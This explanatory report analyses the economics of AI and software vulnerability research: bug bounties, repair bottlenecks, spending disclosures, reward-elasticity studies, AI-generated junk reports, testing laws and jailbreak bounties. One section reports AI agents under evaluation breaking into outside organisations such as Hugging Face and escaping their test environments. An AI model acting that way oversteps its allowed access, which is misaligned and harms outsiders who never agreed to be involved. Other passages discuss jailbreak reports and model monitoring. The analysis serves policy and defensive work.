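The study probably understates what the tools can do. 1Password chose flaws that needed complicated repairs, used the models' default settings and capped their costs. It later acknowledged that critics thought these constraints might have held the tools back. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports steady progress on a set of 63 flaws, 33 of which an older AI system had correctly repaired. The team ran each configuration only once. It also had to check patches by hand, because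 some passed every automated test without correctly fixing the flaw.

The bottleneck is likely to be tighter for AI models, because a team that retrains a model has to attack it many more times, in new ways, before it can trust the repair.

More discovery can still be useful when repair is slow, because a team with more reports can choose more serious flaws to repair. Suppose a team has enough staff to repair 60 flaws a month, and checking a report takes a fifth as much work as a repair. One report in ten describes a serious flaw, and the team repairs those first.

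| Reports a month | Serious flaws reported | Repairs the team still has time for | Serious flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Paying for more discovery leads to more repairs of serious flaws until the team receives 200 reports. Beyond that, checking reports takes time away from repairs, and at 300 the team repairs nothing. Google may have been in that position in October, when it stopped accepting most reports to its open-source bounty and blamed a surge of mostly invalid automated submissions. A company with too many reports should spend any additional money on people to check them and repair the flaws. This argument against funding discovery doesn't apply to a company that receives fewer reports than it can handle.

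### Harm that the tests themselves cause

Some tests in 2026 affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published an incident report, and METR published its own account in August. Tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also led to breaches of outside organisations.

Critics of more testing consider it worse than a waste of money when research meant to prevent break-ins causes one, because the company has made outsiders less safe in order to learn about its own product. The danger also grows as agents become more capable, since an agent that is better at attacking computers is better at escaping its test environment.

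Developers can answer that an agent able to do this in a test might also do it for a customer, so it is better to find out before release. That is a good argument for testing, but only when someone is watching closely enough to stop the agent. The critics' argument also applies to only part of the research. A student who types requests into a chatbot with no tools cannot cause this kind of break-in, so the escape of an agent with a network connection is no reason to cut her funding.

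The incidents do show why a developer may spend too little on containment. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of causing a break-in that would cost the developer $2 million and outsiders $20 million. Isolating the test properly would cost the developer $500,000 and cut the chance to 1%. The developer's own expected losses would fall by only $80,000, so it has no financial reason to pay for the isolation. But the combined expected losses of the developer and outsiders would fall by $880,000, which makes the isolation worth buying.

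The developer should therefore pay for the containment and for any damage to outsiders, who had no say in the test. Outsiders should not have to prove that the developer was careless. Full liability would make the $500,000 worth spending. The developer should usually cover an outside evaluator's liability too, because a small non-profit could not pay for a large breach and might otherwise refuse to do the work. An evaluator that ignored agreed safety rules would be an exception.

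Deciding who should run these tests is harder. The developer controls the model and can cut an agent off quickly, but may be in a hurry to release it. An outside evaluator has less reason to rush, but may not have a secure enough network. One sensible arrangement would let only organisations with properly isolated facilities run agents that can attack other computers. Someone outside the testing team would inspect the isolation first and have the power to stop the test. Smaller groups could still design the tests and study the records. This would move the most dangerous work towards large developers and government institutes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants testing to be independent.

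### Display or substance

The most cynical version of this view is that companies pay for discovery because it looks good. A bounty with a large top prize makes a reassuring headline, and it costs little if few researchers win it. A company can also announce that it has found a thousand flaws without saying how many it has fixed. Redesigning an agent to have fewer permissions is harder to advertise and may make the product less convenient.

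A company's motives are hard to prove, and they may not matter much to someone whose files a fix protects. A bounty started for publicity can still lead to useful fixes. A more useful question is what a company would do differently if it wanted the results as well as the publicity.

The amount spent and the number of flaws found are weak evidence, because both kinds of programme can produce large figures. Better evidence would be the share of serious flaws the company has fixed, how long the fixes took, and whether anyone outside the team checked them. It would also help to know whether a finding had ever delayed a release or led the company to remove a profitable feature. OpenAI's two-week training pause is some evidence of this kind, but a delay over a flaw that nobody outside the company had heard of would be more convincing.

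Developers should also test their countermeasures on attacks they have not seen. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises the common practice of testing defences on a fixed collection of old attacks. Suppose a company reports that the attacks in such a collection now succeed 2% of the time, down from 30%. Independent testers then spend the same number of hours devising new attacks on the old model and the new one. If their attacks succeed 30% of the time on the old model and 28% on the new one, the company has mostly learned to block the attacks in its collection. If the rate on the new model is 5%, the money has bought real protection, whatever the company's motives. Before the testers began, the company would have to commit to publishing the result.

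## How much companies spend now and what the law requires

AI developers generally do not publish how much they spend in total on research into AI vulnerabilities, so it is hard to tell from their accounts whether companies spend too little when left alone. They disclose what they pay in bounties, the size of some grants and occasionally a figure for staff or computing power, and much of that money goes to conventional software.

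### What companies disclose

Bounty payments are the easiest spending figures to find. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $17.1 million that year, of which a little over $890,000, or about 5%, went through its AI programme. Google paid four times as much for flaws in its Chrome browser, and the highest-paid Chrome researcher earned $811,000, almost as much as the AI programme paid in total.

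Much of the AI money seems to have come from one event. In April 2025 Google invited researchers to Tokyo to attack its AI products and paid them over $400,000 for more than 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. heise online's *Google* reports that the dedicated AI programme, which opened in October, had paid another $390,000. If the $890,000 includes both, Google paid only about $100,000 for other AI flaws that year. The total therefore depends heavily on which events and programmes Google chooses to run, as well as on how many flaws its products have.

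The $890,000 is only a rough figure for what Google paid for weaknesses in AI. Its Chrome programme now rewards flaws in the browser's AI features, and its Android programme paid for weaknesses in the version of the Gemini model that runs on phones, including a way past the lock screen.

Microsoft paid more, over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The article gives no separate figure for flaws in AI products. It mentions a steep rise in reports that researchers produced with the help of AI, but most flaws that AI finds are in ordinary code.

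A payout total from Anthropic's public bounty on the platform HackerOne would be no more useful, because that programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks through a separate programme. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, compared seven developers and found that Anthropic, Google and Meta offered money for at least some kinds of model flaw. It listed no such payments at OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI has since opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026).

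Grants are larger than Google's AI bounties, but their purposes are broader. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (Business Today, 2026). The fund supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, and only some of that research concerns attacks. A month later, a group including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft pledged $12.5 million to two bodies that protect open-source software. According to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), one aim was to help maintainers cope with worthless AI-generated reports.

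Figures for computing power are rarer. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded the system that watches its models during internal training and testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model) that it monitors. The share of a company's total computing power that monitoring uses therefore depends on how much inference is monitored. If monitored inference took up a quarter of the total, monitoring it would use another 5%. OpenAI did not give the share of its total computing power that it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

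Most of that 20% also goes to running a countermeasure rather than researching a better one. The system is mainly meant to catch models that misbehave on their own, although the same alarms could help when an outsider has manipulated a model.

### What the figures leave out

The largest omission is probably in-house research. A developer pays its own researchers, buys or rents computers for attacking and retraining models, and hires contractors to test the results. OpenAI argues that developers are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, because independent researchers often cannot get either. That research is likely to be expensive. A company that employed 50 people on it at a cost of $1 million each would spend $50 million a year, almost three times Google's bounty total, and might never publish the figure.

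Even an honest company would struggle to calculate how much it spends on research into AI vulnerabilities and countermeasures. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of building the product, and an engineer who limits what an agent can do is working on both its design and its security. Companies could classify this work differently, so two that do identical work could report very different totals.

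Bounty totals leave out the cost of reading reports. Google's open-source programme received 192 reports in 2025 and paid just under $330,000 for 62 of them, according to heise online. Staff still had to assess the other 130. The totals also leave out the time of researchers who searched for weeks and found nothing.

### The same figures beside revenue

Bounties are tiny relative to revenue. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million in the year to June 2025, or about $6 for every $100,000 of its roughly $282 billion in revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so Google paid outside researchers about $4 for every $100,000, including 22 cents through its AI programme.

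Google's bug bounty payments look generous compared with other companies'. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* reports that the average active programme on HackerOne paid almost $42,000 in the year to June 2025. Google paid 21 times that for AI flaws alone.

Neither comparison shows whether Google spends enough. That depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, including harm to people outside the company. Revenue is a poor guide to this, because a new training method costs about the same to develop at a large company as at a small one. Suppose a developer with $1 billion of revenue spends $20 million (2%) on such research, and one with $50 billion spends $200 million (0.4%). If all the projects worth doing at either company would cost $150 million, the larger company spends more than it needs to, despite spending a smaller share of its revenue, and the smaller company's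 budget would not cover most of the projects.

The total that a bounty pays out is just as hard to interpret. An online forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, suggests several explanations for small payouts at OpenAI. The most likely, according to the post, is that the systems were already mostly robust. Other possibilities are that too few people were looking, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The post criticises OpenAI for not showing which reports it accepts or why, which leaves outsiders unable to tell which explanation is right.

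The published spending totals neither confirm nor refute the economists' argument that companies will underspend. Better evidence would be a list of promising projects that nobody funded, with an estimate of the harm each might have prevented. Records of serious flaws that went unfixed because a team lacked staff would also help.

### Proposals for a fixed share

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had at the time to a new team called Superalignment, which was to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised share would fall to 2%.

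The team lasted less than a year. Citing about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave it the promised computing power and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. If the sources were right, the refusals are more informative than the percentage, because they mean researchers had planned experiments they could not run. The refusals don't prove that OpenAI made the wrong choice, since every research team wants more chips and outsiders don't know what else OpenAI used them for.

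In May 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a broader proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Research on resisting attacks would count towards that third, but so would work on bias or on understanding how models reason. A company could therefore meet the target without spending any more on vulnerabilities.

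The advantage of a fixed share is that safety spending would grow automatically as companies spent more on making their models more capable. But the target would be easy to game. A company with a research budget of $3 billion that now counts $400 million as safety work would need another $600 million to reach a third, and it could find much of that by relabelling ordinary product testing. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States has adopted such a target.

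### Duties to test one's own models

Existing law relies on testing and disclosure, and a duty to test one's own models does not require a company to fund research that others can use. The European Union's AI Act has the most direct testing requirement, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

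The Act does not specify how many attacks a developer must try or how much it must spend. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, gives more detail. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but the code makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while only a handful of groups do this work. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only if publication helps reduce the risk, so competitors may learn little from the tests.

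In the United States, state law imposes the main legal duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's own written plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, follow it, and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework, which gives the company some reason to keep it vague. The law is also concerned with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, so the flaw in the student's e-mail assistant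 would fall well outside it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. How much vulnerability research the audits lead to will depend on whether auditors attack the models or only check the company's paperwork.

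| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Testing of the developer's own models | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025 | Required, including adversarial testing | Not required by the Act itself |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Required of signatories | Usually required of signatories |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Set by the company's own framework | Disclosure of any outside evaluation |
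| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Set by the company's own framework | No annual audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Set by the company's own framework | Annual audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised by signatories | Promised by signatories |

None of these rules requires developers to pay for research that others can use. California's law comes closest, with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute that independent researchers could use. But the state would pay for it, and only if the legislature provided the money.

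California's revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a smaller developer may have a capable model but few staff to test it. Requiring small companies to test as thoroughly as large ones might put them out of business. Free research would help them more, but the laws do not fund it.

### The White House accord and the federal bill

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not legally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits each company to four layers of checks: monitoring its models, having an internal team test the controls, bringing in an outside auditor or evaluator, and making a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

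Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. A company that hires evaluators to attack its models for three months and one that commissions a week's review of documents could therefore both claim to have kept the promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings might produce something useful to other developers, but the accord sets no budget for them. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

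Congress had not done so by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law. The Trump administration has tried to hold them back with a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is not a statute and does not repeal those laws.

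The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what states can require. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover these same subjects.

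On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also add audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. She may proceed without him in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

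## Whether higher bounties bring in more serious software flaws

Companies have paid bounties for ordinary software flaws for much longer than for weaknesses in AI models, so the best evidence on whether higher rewards bring better findings comes from software. In the model where researchers race attackers to find the same flaw, a higher reward protects a company only if it makes researchers search harder. Economists measure this response as a supply elasticity, the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. If a company doubles its reward and researchers report 20% more flaws, the elasticity is 0.2.

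### Google's increase in July 2024

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied an increase in the rewards offered by the bounty programme that covers Google's own websites and online services. The rewards had hardly changed since 2013. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, but left the rewards for its least important products unchanged.

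The data cover 957 distinct flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The team left out flaws from grants and special events. It stopped at the end of 2024 because in 2025 several other companies raised their rewards and AI tools for finding flaws became popular.

After the rewards increased, the average number of flaws rose from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, about 37%. In two other Google programmes, whose published rewards stayed the same, the average rose by 11%. Because other factors can also raise an average, the team used the trends before and after July 2024 to test for a sudden jump that month. The estimated jump was 10 flaws a month, but the 95% interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. The study therefore does not establish that the higher rewards increased the total number of flaws.

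The total may also have risen because of publicity around a separate bounty for cloud products, which Google launched in October 2024 with similar rewards. When the team removed all cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the original programme, the total no longer rose. But a large grant to some of the programme's best researchers in December 2024 may have held down the non-cloud total.

The evidence is better for the most valuable flaws.

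| Kind of flaw | Flaws a month before | Flaws a month after | Rise in average reward paid | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Report of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.33 | about 3.33 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

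The approximate figures for the top tier follow from its elasticity, its reported increase of three flaws a month and the change in its share of the total. The top tier was also the only one of the three valuable groups with a statistically significant jump in July 2024, of about 2.3 flaws a month. Something else may have changed at the same time, but Wang and colleagues regard this jump as the closest they come to evidence of cause and effect.

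### Why the elasticities differ so much

The groups in the table overlap because they are based on different things. The tier depends on which product has the flaw, and the top tier is for products where a flaw could have a global impact. Severity describes what an attack could do. Quality is how Google's reviewers judged the report itself.

The top-tier elasticity is so high partly because Google had been receiving only about one such flaw every three months. Three more a month is a tenfold increase, but it amounts to only about 20 flaws in the half-year after the change. The interval is so wide because a few more or fewer flaws would have changed the estimate substantially. Google also rearranged the categories in its reward table that July, so some of the increase could reflect how its staff classified flaws.

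Researchers had good reason to move to these targets, because the rewards for them rose the most. The share of flaws in Google's ordinary products fell by about half. Researchers can also improve the quality of a report with extra work, for example by showing exactly when an attack succeeds. But the interval for quality extends well below 1, so the number of excellent reports may have risen by a smaller percentage than the reward.

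Google was already receiving about ten flaws of high or critical severity a month, so there was less room for a large percentage increase. This elasticity is also lower because Wang and colleagues calculated it from the average reward that Google paid, which depends on the mix of flaws as well as on the published prices. Suppose a company pays $2,000 each for ten flaws one month. The next month it pays the same for ten similar flaws and $50,000 each for two in a more sensitive product. The number of flaws has risen by 20% and the average reward by 400%, which gives an elasticity of 0.05, even though the reward for the cheaper flaws has not changed.

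Much of the increase in valuable flaws reported came from experienced researchers in the programme. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them found far more than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to come across and need only enough money to make the paperwork worthwhile, while a few look for flaws for a living and choose targets by the size of the bounty.

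Almost none of the productive newcomers came from Google's other programmes. They may have come from other companies' programmes, but the data cannot show whether they did. If so, part of Google's gain came from drawing researchers away from those companies, and Google would have gained less if its competitors had raised their rewards too.

The increase was expensive. Google's monthly bill, estimated by multiplying the number of flaws by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 before July 2024 to $202,000 afterwards. Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase of 13 flaws a month, each extra flaw cost about $11,500. If Google cared only about the three extra top-tier flaws, each cost almost $50,000. That may be cheap for a flaw that could expose accounts around the world, but most of the extra money went to kinds of flaws Google was already getting for less.

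All six researchers were affiliated with Google, which has some interest in showing that its bounty works, though the team did publish the weak result for the total. They used Google's private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The team also could not tell whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws. Later in 2025, the number of top-tier and exceptional reports began to decline, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier flaws. A large increase in bounties may therefore bring only a temporary rise in valuable reports.

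### The lower estimate from HackerOne

A 2021 study by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng seems to contradict Google's result. As Oyama and colleagues describe it, the study used more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne and found a low median elasticity. Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers work mainly for reasons other than money, such as reputation.

Their estimate is compatible with Google's, because Google's elasticity for all flaws was also low. Suppose a programme that receives 99 ordinary flaws and one outstanding flaw a month doubles its rewards, and the next month receives 116 ordinary flaws and four outstanding ones. The elasticity is 0.2 for all flaws but 3 for the outstanding ones. Someone who measured only the total would conclude that money hardly mattered, even though the programme received four times as many of the flaws it most wanted.

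The two studies also looked at different kinds of change. Google, which professionals already knew, roughly tripled its highest rewards. A typical HackerOne programme is much smaller, as its average annual payout of about $42,000 suggests, and a modest increase there may not persuade a professional to leave a better-paid target. The HackerOne data end in 2020, before AI tools changed how people search for flaws.

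Together, the studies support raising rewards for the most serious flaws rather than raising every reward by the same percentage. But the Google study counted only valid flaws, and bounties also attract worthless reports.

### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Writing a convincing report used to take hours, which discouraged people who had found no flaw from sending one. AI can now produce one almost for free. Suppose a report costs $2 to generate and has one chance in 1,000 of winning $10,000. On average, the sender wins $10 for every $2 spent, so sending thousands is profitable. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, the company spends $100,000 on checking for every $10,000 reward it pays. Raising the reward to $100,000 would make it worth sending reports with only one chance in 10,000 of winning.

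The project behind curl, a free program for transferring data, had this problem. According to LWN, the project paid $500 for minor flaws and up to $10,000 for critical ones, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thought this was why people labelled every report critical. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He criticised some offenders in public and banned others, who could open new accounts the next day. ITPro reports that the project once received seven AI-generated submissions in 16 hours. It ended the bounty in January 2026.

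The number of reports fell at first, though Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, noted in February that some worthless ones were still arriving. In March the project returned to HackerOne without offering any money. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

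Stenberg thinks the reports became more accurate because the tools improved, not because removing the reward drove away opportunists. Asked on social media what the project had done to improve the reports, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). People sent these reports without any promise of payment.

Even accurate reports took a lot of work. In one batch of 45 findings from an AI tool, curl (2026) confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The project handled no security reports in July so its team could take a holiday. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept its private channel for the most serious ones. A higher bounty would not have helped, because the project already had more credible reports than its team could comfortably read.

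### Who stopped paying, and who paid more

Other programmes closed because of poor reports. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bug bounty on 1 October 2026, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Reviewers faced thousands of invalid reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*, which gives no source for the figure. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, the steps and components used to build its software. It also sends researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements instead of reports, and has promised an update in early 2027.

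Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, also suspended payments because of invalid AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. It still accepts reports but does not pay for them.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that rewards flaws found in open-source software, stopped taking submissions in March because, according to HackerOne, researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost its funding for rewards as a result. A better filter for invalid reports, which would help Google, would not give volunteers more time to repair real flaws.

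In September 2026, Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* reported that Intel had suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 and opened a reporting programme with no rewards. Phoronix suspected that AI-generated reports had played a part, but Intel gave no explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* reported that Intel had been considering better rewards in January. Intel's *bug bounty program* page credits the old programme with 105 of the 231 flaws the company dealt with in 2020. If Intel publishes figures for the new programme, a sharp fall in reports would be useful evidence of what the rewards had achieved.

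By contrast, OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in its software in November 2026. It has a separate bounty for how its models behave. Help Net Security reports that a critical flaw in a main product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum base reward, for an exceptional flaw, is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

OpenAI's bonuses fit the evidence from Google quite well. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, and a reliable demonstration of a flaw also makes it easier for engineers to fix. Its five-level loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to established researchers, the group that produced much of Google's increase. People who send thousands of worthless reports gain little from either bonus. They could still try for the base reward, so OpenAI will have to check more reports if the larger rewards attract them.

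OpenAI, whose engineers already use its own models to reproduce flaws, also has the resources to run checks that a volunteer project cannot. It has good reason to welcome some AI-assisted reports. Tom's Hardware notes that researchers at the security company Hacktron used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, to find a chain of flaws for which OpenAI paid $6,500. OpenAI has not yet published results that would show whether the new rewards bring in more such findings.

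### Making it harder to report

Some bounty platforms have kept the rewards but made reports harder to submit. Oyama and colleagues list several of their rules. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam but returns if the researcher made an honest mistake.

A deposit can deter mass submissions. In the earlier example, the sender expected to win $10 from a report that cost $2. A $20 deposit would turn that expected gain of $8 into a loss of about $12. It would matter little to a skilled researcher with an even chance of winning $10,000, especially if the platform returned deposits for honest mistakes.

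Other barriers can stop good reports. The security company GitGuardian told several programmes about private keys that had leaked online. Some reviewers closed the reports without paying because they wanted proof that the keys could do harm, which GitGuardian could have provided only by carrying out an attack.

Oyama and colleagues added such barriers to the game in which researchers race attackers. In their version, an expert joins a programme only if the expected gain from searching covers the cost of taking part, including any deposit or extra paperwork. The company also pays for triage, at a cost equal to the experts' total search effort multiplied by the "triage burden", which is higher when each report takes longer to check or when the same effort produces more reports.

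In the main example, stricter rules raise the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.1750. The number of experts, which the model treats as continuous, falls from 25.81 to 8.79. Each remaining expert searches about 17% harder because there are fewer rivals for the reward, but the experts' total effort falls by 60%, from about 9.25 to 3.68. The ten attackers never use the platform, so the rules do not slow them down, and they find more of the flaws first.

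The company therefore suffers more damage but pays for fewer rewards and less triage. The table gives the total of these three costs.

| Triage burden | Cost before stricter rules | Cost after stricter rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |
| 0.20 | 14.950 | 15.013 | +0.062 |
| 0.40 | 16.801 | 15.748 | −1.053 |
| 0.60 | 18.651 | 16.483 | −2.168 |

When triage is free, the company loses 1.177 units under the stricter rules, because the extra damage is greater than the saving on rewards. The rules also reduce the experts' effort by about 5.575, which saves the company about 5.575 × *b*, where *b* is the triage burden. At a burden of 0.20, this saving is 1.115, which leaves a loss of 0.062. The company is better off with the stricter rules when *b* is above about 0.211.

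These are units in a calibrated model, and nobody has observed them at a real company. Oyama and colleagues chose example values instead of estimating them from data, so a company cannot compare its triage bill with 0.211. The result depends heavily on how much attackers stand to gain. With values that make attackers less likely to find flaws first, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the rules that slightly hurt the company at a burden of 0.20 would no longer hurt it.

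The model probably makes barriers look worse than they are for a company flooded with worthless reports, because every report in the model comes from an expert's real search. Platforms introduced most of these rules to stop people who had not searched properly. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which the chance that two parties found the same flaw was under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If the overlap is that small in the short run, losing a researcher helps attackers less than the model suggests.

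In the main example, a company that can change its reward at any time never benefits from the barriers, because if it has too many reports it can lower the reward, which also saves money. But curl cut its reward to nothing and then received twice as many reports as in 2025. In the model, barriers can help in such a case if triage is expensive enough, because paying less does not deter people who will take part even without a reward.

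A platform may not notice when its rules do harm. In the main example, each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.69% to 2.30%, so the average researcher looks more successful while the programme as a whole finds less. A better check is to compare what the company saves on rewards and triage with the most damage that the missing reports could have prevented. Suppose a new rule saves $50,000 a month, but the company receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws each month. If a successful attack through one of those flaws would cost less than $25,000, the rule has saved money even if attackers find both. If an attack would cost $1 million, the company cannot tell whether the rule has saved money, because it does not know whether attackers have found either flaw.

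## Whether bounties and contests work for AI models

A software bounty works when the researcher and the company can agree that a flaw exists, how serious it is, who reported it first and whether the company has fixed it. All four are harder to agree on when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. Most developers therefore invite the public to report attacks that harm a product's users, and pay for jailbreaks only in small private programmes, if at all.

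### Four things that are hard to agree on

A company may not be able to reproduce a flaw in an AI model even from a clear video of it. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that closely related models can answer the same request differently, and that a flaw may disappear and return as training changes. When an attack fails, the staff checking it cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. They would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a rare attack succeed, compared with five for an attack that works half the time.

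A dispute over severity became public in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the order, denied that any jailbreak had occurred and thought the model had done ordinary defensive work. Bounty hunters can hardly predict what a company will pay for a finding if a government and a leading specialist can disagree about whether it is a flaw at all.

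Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working tool, and how easily others could discover it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the draft compares each jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak ranks as severe only if it gives them an ability they could not easily get elsewhere, or saves them a good deal of skill, time or money. It can therefore become less severe, and presumably less valuable, when a free model offers attackers the same help. Anthropic has an interest in the scale because one of its models had just been at the centre of the dispute.

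Duplicates are a problem because bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose 30 people send a company differently worded jailbreaks and the reward is $5,000 per weakness. The company owes $5,000 if they all found the same weakness, but $150,000 if each found a different one. It could introduce a countermeasure against the first jailbreak and treat any others that stop working as duplicates. But researchers would have to wait for their money, and a broad filter might also stop unrelated jailbreaks, which would save the company money at the researchers' expense.

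0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, pays for some duplicate reports. If it receives matching reports of a medium or more serious flaw within seven days of the first, the researchers share the bounty. For a minor flaw, the second person to report it gets half the reward and the third gets a fifth, so three reports of a minor flaw with a $500 reward cost 0DIN $850. 0DIN still has to decide which reports match, but an honest researcher loses less money if it decides wrongly.

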